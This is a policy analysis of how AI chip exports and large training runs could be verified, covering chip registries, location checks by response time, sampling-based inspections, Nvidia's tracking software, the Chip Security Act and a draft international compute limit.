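The missing growth media also contributed to a later mistake. UN inspectors had calculated how much anthrax Iraq could have made from materials it had not accounted for. In January 2003, President George W. Bush cited enough material to make more than 25,000 liters and said Iraq had given no evidence of destroying it. The figure was an estimate of what Iraq could once have produced, but it sounded like the size of a current stockpile. The Iraq Survey Group found no such stockpile. It judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed the rest of its bulk agent soon afterward. Because Iraq had not kept adequate records of the destruction, by 2003 it could not have proved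 its account even where that account was true.

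## Chip registries, location checks and inspections

A register of AI chips would create the kind of records that Iraq lacked in 2003, and would do so before anyone had reason to dispute them. Most proposals combine a register with remote location checks and inspections. These measures mainly strengthen the first two of the six claims that link a delivery to a trained model, which are that the record is true and that the chips arrived and stayed.

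In the earlier chain of invented probabilities, proving both of those claims beyond doubt would raise the probability of the whole accusation only from 18% to 22%. For a risky buyer whose chips had a 40% chance of staying where they were delivered, the same proof would raise it from 8% to 22%. Registers and location checks are therefore most useful where smuggling is likely, but they don't remove most of the doubt about training.

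### Shavit's chip-owner directory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives an early and detailed proposal for a directory of chips and their owners. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the size suited to efficient training, so monitors could count the chips as they were made. Each company that then cut, packaged or carried the chips would be responsible for any batch that disappeared before the next company took over. The directory would list each chip's unique number under its final owner's name, and its keeper would update the entry whenever the owner resold or scrapped the chip.

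Shavit pairs the directory of chip owners with a log on each chip, because ownership alone is not evidence of training. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would compute and save a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later draw serial numbers at random from the directory and examine those chips, either in the data center or at a neutral site. They would confirm that the owner still had each chip, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner would then have to produce a training transcript that accounted for every fingerprint.

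Inspectors can't sample chips that are missing from the directory. If an owner hid 5,000 of its 100,000 chips and trained only on those, inspectors could examine all of the other 95,000 and find no evidence of the training.

If the chip directory is complete, inspectors need to examine only a small sample. Suppose a rule bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and an owner of 100,000 H100s secretly continues a run to twice that limit. Completing the second half in a year would require at least 314 chips running at full speed, or about 0.3% of the stock. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, so a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of having saved one in the past month. Inspectors who examined about 770 random chips over the year would have a 90% chance of finding at least one incriminating fingerprint.

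Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could carry out these inspections worldwide, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents in total. The actual stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and growing fast, so it may already have passed 30 million. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to total computing power.

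The directory supports the first two claims, and the fingerprints support the claims that the chips ran training and that it was the alleged run. The directory also identifies the chips' owner, but this doesn't settle the last claim, because a cloud customer may have ordered the run.

Shavit presents the system as a design with several unsolved problems. One is that the same chips also run work such as climate models, and the chip's software can't easily distinguish the jobs it should log from the rest. Until it can, owners would have to exempt some chips from logging. A clean inspection would then rule out a forbidden run only on the chips the owner had agreed to have monitored.

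### Chain of custody and the monthly reports

BIS's records fall well short of such a directory. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explain that BIS gets quantities and end users from license applications and export filings. These records give totals for what companies have shipped, but don't show what is at a site now. BIS used to require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centers with Data Center Validated End User authorization, but its November 2026 rule abolished that authorization.

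An auditor could trace a random sample of chips through contracts, waybills and receiving logs to the final site. Companies that certify sustainable commodities use a similar method. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness for chips as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies. Chips also get harder to trace further down the supply chain, where a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips.

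*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. An investigator who found a chip in the wrong place could then consult one register instead of contacting a series of resellers, each of which could deny responsibility for the chip.

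The monthly reports required by the November 2026 rule are a more modest step. They cover only license-exempt shipments to five specified countries, and only if the recipient has an American headquarters or parent. Exporters must file them by the first business day of the following month.

These reports should make it harder to invent a sale or conceal who owns the recipient. However, National Law Review's list of required items does not include serial numbers. If a company reports 1,000 H100s in January and another 1,000 in March, and an inspector later finds only 1,000 at the site, the reports can't show which consignment is missing. They also don't cover what happens after a transaction, so a recipient that stored the chips for a year would look the same as one that began training the next day.

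### How a response time limits a distance

A register lists where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. Satellite positioning works badly for this because the signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Most proposals instead estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message.

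A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a fresh challenge over the internet, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometers from a server for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia, the chip is within 400 kilometers. It cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fiber, and 13 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

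A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a dishonest operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Hainan or from a nearby chip on a congested network. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near a landmark but can't by itself prove that the chip has left.

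Precision depends on having an honest server nearby. In the same paper's tests, the method located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 kilometers where servers were close together, but an older V100 only to within 298 kilometers where the nearest server was farther away. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait, and it can't show which of two buildings in the same city holds the chip.

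The check depends on the chip's signature as much as on the timing, because without a signature the operator could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer for chips in Shenzhen. To fake signed replies, the operator would have to extract the secret key from each chip, so the hardware has to protect the key against someone with unlimited physical access. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found in 2024 that software alone could probably add this kind of check to chips fairly cheaply. A more secure version puts the chip and a trusted processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to extract the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing that version would take one to two years, and that producing it and retrofitting existing chips would take another year.

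The location check also requires the chip to be switched on and connected, so it is of little use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. US authorities have partly filled this gap with tracking devices. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that they secretly put these devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted.

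A chip's failure to answer a location check is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling. Suppose 100 of 10,000 registered chips have been smuggled to China and never reply, and 2% of the other 9,900 are off for repair on any given day. About 298 chips will fail to reply, and only about a third of them will have been smuggled. If the operator checks again a month later and most of the repaired chips have returned, the list of chips that missed both checks will be much shorter, and an inspector can look for those.

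Regular replies from the same chip support the second claim well, since they show that the chip stayed in the area throughout an alleged training run. They also support the third slightly, because the chip must have been running when it replied. But it might have been idle the rest of the time, and a chip replies in the same way whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

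On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data center chips, and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software tracks chips' locations using server data and communication delays.

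One hundred thousand chips is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counted worldwide. The requirement should raise that share, but Nvidia has not said when it will start and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalties for customers that refuse. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, which excludes a company that bought servers for its own use, or claimed to.

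The announcement weakens the argument that location checks are impractical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

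Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, observes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location checks are one of about four options for this mechanism. Another is "periodic" on-site audits, which the bill does not require to be random or unannounced. An owner that knew the audit date could bring chips back for the day or borrow some. The department could close that gap in its rules by requiring audits to take place at short notice.

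Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3, 2026 to include the act in the annual defense bill. The act had not become law by early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. If the final text keeps the one-year limit, the requirement might not apply until late 2027.

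The act concerns diversion, so a chip that stayed in Malaysia and trained a Chinese company's model there would pass every location check. The act also would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting, though this would establish only who had permission to run the chip.

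### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector with a good register doesn't need to see every chip. Suppose that a share *q* of the registered chips is missing, and that the inspector draws *n* serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines. Each draw has a probability of 1 − *q* of picking a chip that is present, so the probability that all of them are present is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector needs this to be no more than 5%:

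n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − q)

For small shares, this is roughly 3 divided by *q*.

| Share missing | Missing from a stock of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of random checks needed hardly depends on the total number of chips, unless the checks cover a large share of them. If 1% of only 1,000 chips are missing, about 260 checks give a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips, and about 37% of them were not in Nvidia's count. Seven random checks against the import records would have had a 95% chance of picking at least one of those uncounted chips.

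Inspectors should base the share of missing chips they aim to detect on the size of cluster that worries them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips. If that many were missing from an owner's stock of 10,000, they would make up a fifth of it, and checking 14 chips would probably reveal that some were gone. In a country with a million chips, they would make up only 0.2%, and inspectors would need to check about 1,460.

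The formula assumes that every chip on the register is equally likely to be drawn. Checking 299 chips in one building doesn't meet that condition if the missing chips are supposed to be in another. The inspector should draw from the whole register and go where the selected chips are supposed to be, or have the servers sent to a central site. The owner must not have time to move chips around after learning which ones were drawn.

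The sample size also assumes that a missing chip can't pass as present. If an owner can use copied labels to make half of its missing chips appear present, a 1% shortage looks like 0.5% and the inspector needs 598 checks. If it can do this for all of them, as prosecutors say happened with the dummy servers in Thailand, no sample is large enough. Reading chips' identification numbers electronically from running machines therefore helps more than checking several hundred more labels.

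Inspectors can't find unregistered chips by sampling from the register. To find them, they have to choose machines on the data center floor and look up their numbers in the register. This finds unregistered chips at known sites but not at secret ones.

Chips can be missing for innocent reasons. If 1% of an honest owner's chips are away for repair, a sample of 299 will include about three of them. The inspector then needs to see the repair company's receipts, and has reason for suspicion only if the owner can't provide them.

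### Methods that could start within a year

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that regulators could implement in about a year. They treat where the chips are, who uses them and what they are used for as separate questions. The table gives their rating of each method's effectiveness and lists the claims each method supports.

| Method | What the checker does | Rating | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
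| Document tracing | Follows sampled chips through the sales and shipping papers | Low | The record is true |
| On-site inspection | Visits and compares serial numbers with the register | High | The record is true; the chips stayed |
| Video inspection or guided walkthrough | Views the site remotely | Medium | The chips stayed |
| Random return request | Has the owner send back chosen chips at short notice | High | The chips stayed |
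| Response-time check | Measures the delay from known servers | High | The chips stayed and, in part, ran |
| Customer checks, and audits of them | Looks for hidden owners and restricted companies | Medium | The work was for the party alleged |
| Line-of-business comparison | Compares the declared use with the customer's known business | Low | The chips ran training, very weakly |
| Computing audit | Reviews how much capacity a cloud company gave each customer | Medium | The work was for the party alleged |

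The three methods rated high all concern the chips' location. The only method that addresses the type of work, comparing the order with the customer's business, is rated low. It might expose a furniture importer that ordered 1,000 H100s, but a company that sells AI services could plausibly use the same chips for training, serving users or both.

A random return request is probably the hardest of these methods to fool, because the owner has to hand over the chip itself, which the inspector can test in a laboratory. It would be unpopular, because the owner loses the use of expensive hardware while it is away. Video is much cheaper, but an owner could stage the room or generate the footage with AI.

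Computing audits come closest to supplying the evidence missing from an accusation based on shipment records. Like rental bills, they connect chips to a customer but do not show whether that customer was training a model.

The paper recommends combining these methods, with response-time checks running continuously and inspectors visiting when something looks wrong. Staffing is a serious constraint, and BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. The $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal 2027 would probably not fully solve these problems, according to the paper. It suggests that BIS accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

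### A limit of 16 H100s

An international ban on large training runs would need much more than export controls do, because it would also apply to chips that nobody had smuggled. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries.

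The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Members would search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, power data, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The draft would also count chips as one cluster if they are connected by fast enough links or work on the same job, so an owner couldn't avoid the limit by splitting them between rooms.

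The limit of 16 H100s makes a forbidden run impractically slow. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (two years at perfect efficiency). They could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so the limit does not prevent small unapproved runs.

In this scheme, keeping 24 H100s together in an unmonitored building is itself a violation, so inspectors who found them would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model. The draft does not presume training from the presence of chips. Its only presumption is that unauthorized AI development above its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, and this applies only once that development has been established.

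The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues allows people to keep using existing AI models, so the presence of chips at a site isn't enough to show that prohibited training is taking place. Operators of a monitored site might lawfully use 50,000 chips to answer users' questions, but they could also use the same chips for a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues therefore treat finding the chips as a condition for checking their use, and separately provide for inspectors with continuing physical access to determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the number of inspections.

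An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections. Its decisions to act require consensus, and if that rule covers inspections, either country could block one on its own territory. The draft partly compensates for this weakness by protecting each country's right to gather its own intelligence, and a refusal would itself be a warning to the other side.

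Better training methods would also weaken the limit over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about two after two years to provide the same protection. This is one reason they also want to restrict some AI research, the most controversial part of the draft.

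### Chips already sold and chips made elsewhere

Millions of chips left the factory before anyone tracked them. Shavit accepts that some may be impossible to find or to equip with secure logs, but expects them to matter less as newer chips become faster. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Some unmonitored H100s may be tolerable if an agreement only needs to detect the largest training runs of 2030, but not if it sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed could finish a run of that size in about a month.

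Software updates can add older chips to a location scheme, as Fleet Intelligence does, but only if the chips' owners install them, which smugglers won't do. An update is still useful if it makes every honest owner's chips visible, because investigators can then concentrate on the chips that never appear.

A register based on US export controls would also miss accelerators that China designs and makes for itself. Shavit proposes monitoring every advanced chip factory and finding new ones through their purchases of lithography machines, which print the circuits. That would need China's cooperation. The draft agreement covers Chinese-made chips and lists CloudMatrix 384, a system built from Huawei processors, among the clusters that would need monitoring. Accelerators that never leave the United States are another gap. National Law Review points out that the November 2026 rule doesn't cover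 computing rented from an American data center, and the Chip Security Act applies only to chips sent abroad.

### Privacy, cost and trust in the register

Nvidia has said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that a response-time check reveals a chip's identity and rough location but not its data. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, adds that the bill expressly does not require kill switches or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. Data centers without an internet connection could use on-site audits instead of response-time checks.

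That answer works well for location checks, but less well for schemes that examine what the chips compute. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors would need to verify training transcripts without seeing the data, and Scher and colleagues admit that their inspections could leak sensitive information. More valuable evidence carries a greater privacy risk, because whatever distinguishes training from other work also reveals something about the owner's business.

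Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking would impose major costs on trusted American companies, create new security weaknesses and do little to stop Chinese developers. He would prefer better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud services. CSET acknowledges the limitations but judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects remote checks to scale better than inspections. It thinks their main value is in generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. Vetting would also leave a gap, because it takes place before the sale, and the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly passed it with false documents. Cloud monitoring can provide evidence of who used the chips, which no location check can establish.

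Whoever keeps the register and runs the servers can also make mistakes or lie. Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence, and evidence that its customers were smugglers would embarrass it. CSET therefore recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers. That might satisfy Congress, but China probably wouldn't accept an American-certified register as proof in a treaty dispute. For treaties, Shavit suggests an international body and chip security designs that anyone can examine for hidden weaknesses.

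Random inspections offer some protection against a dishonest keeper of the register. If both sides hold a copy and either can choose which serial numbers to check, inspectors can discover a false entry for a chip that isn't there the same way they discover a missing chip. A chip left out of the register is harder to find, so the factory's production count has to come from someone other than the keeper.
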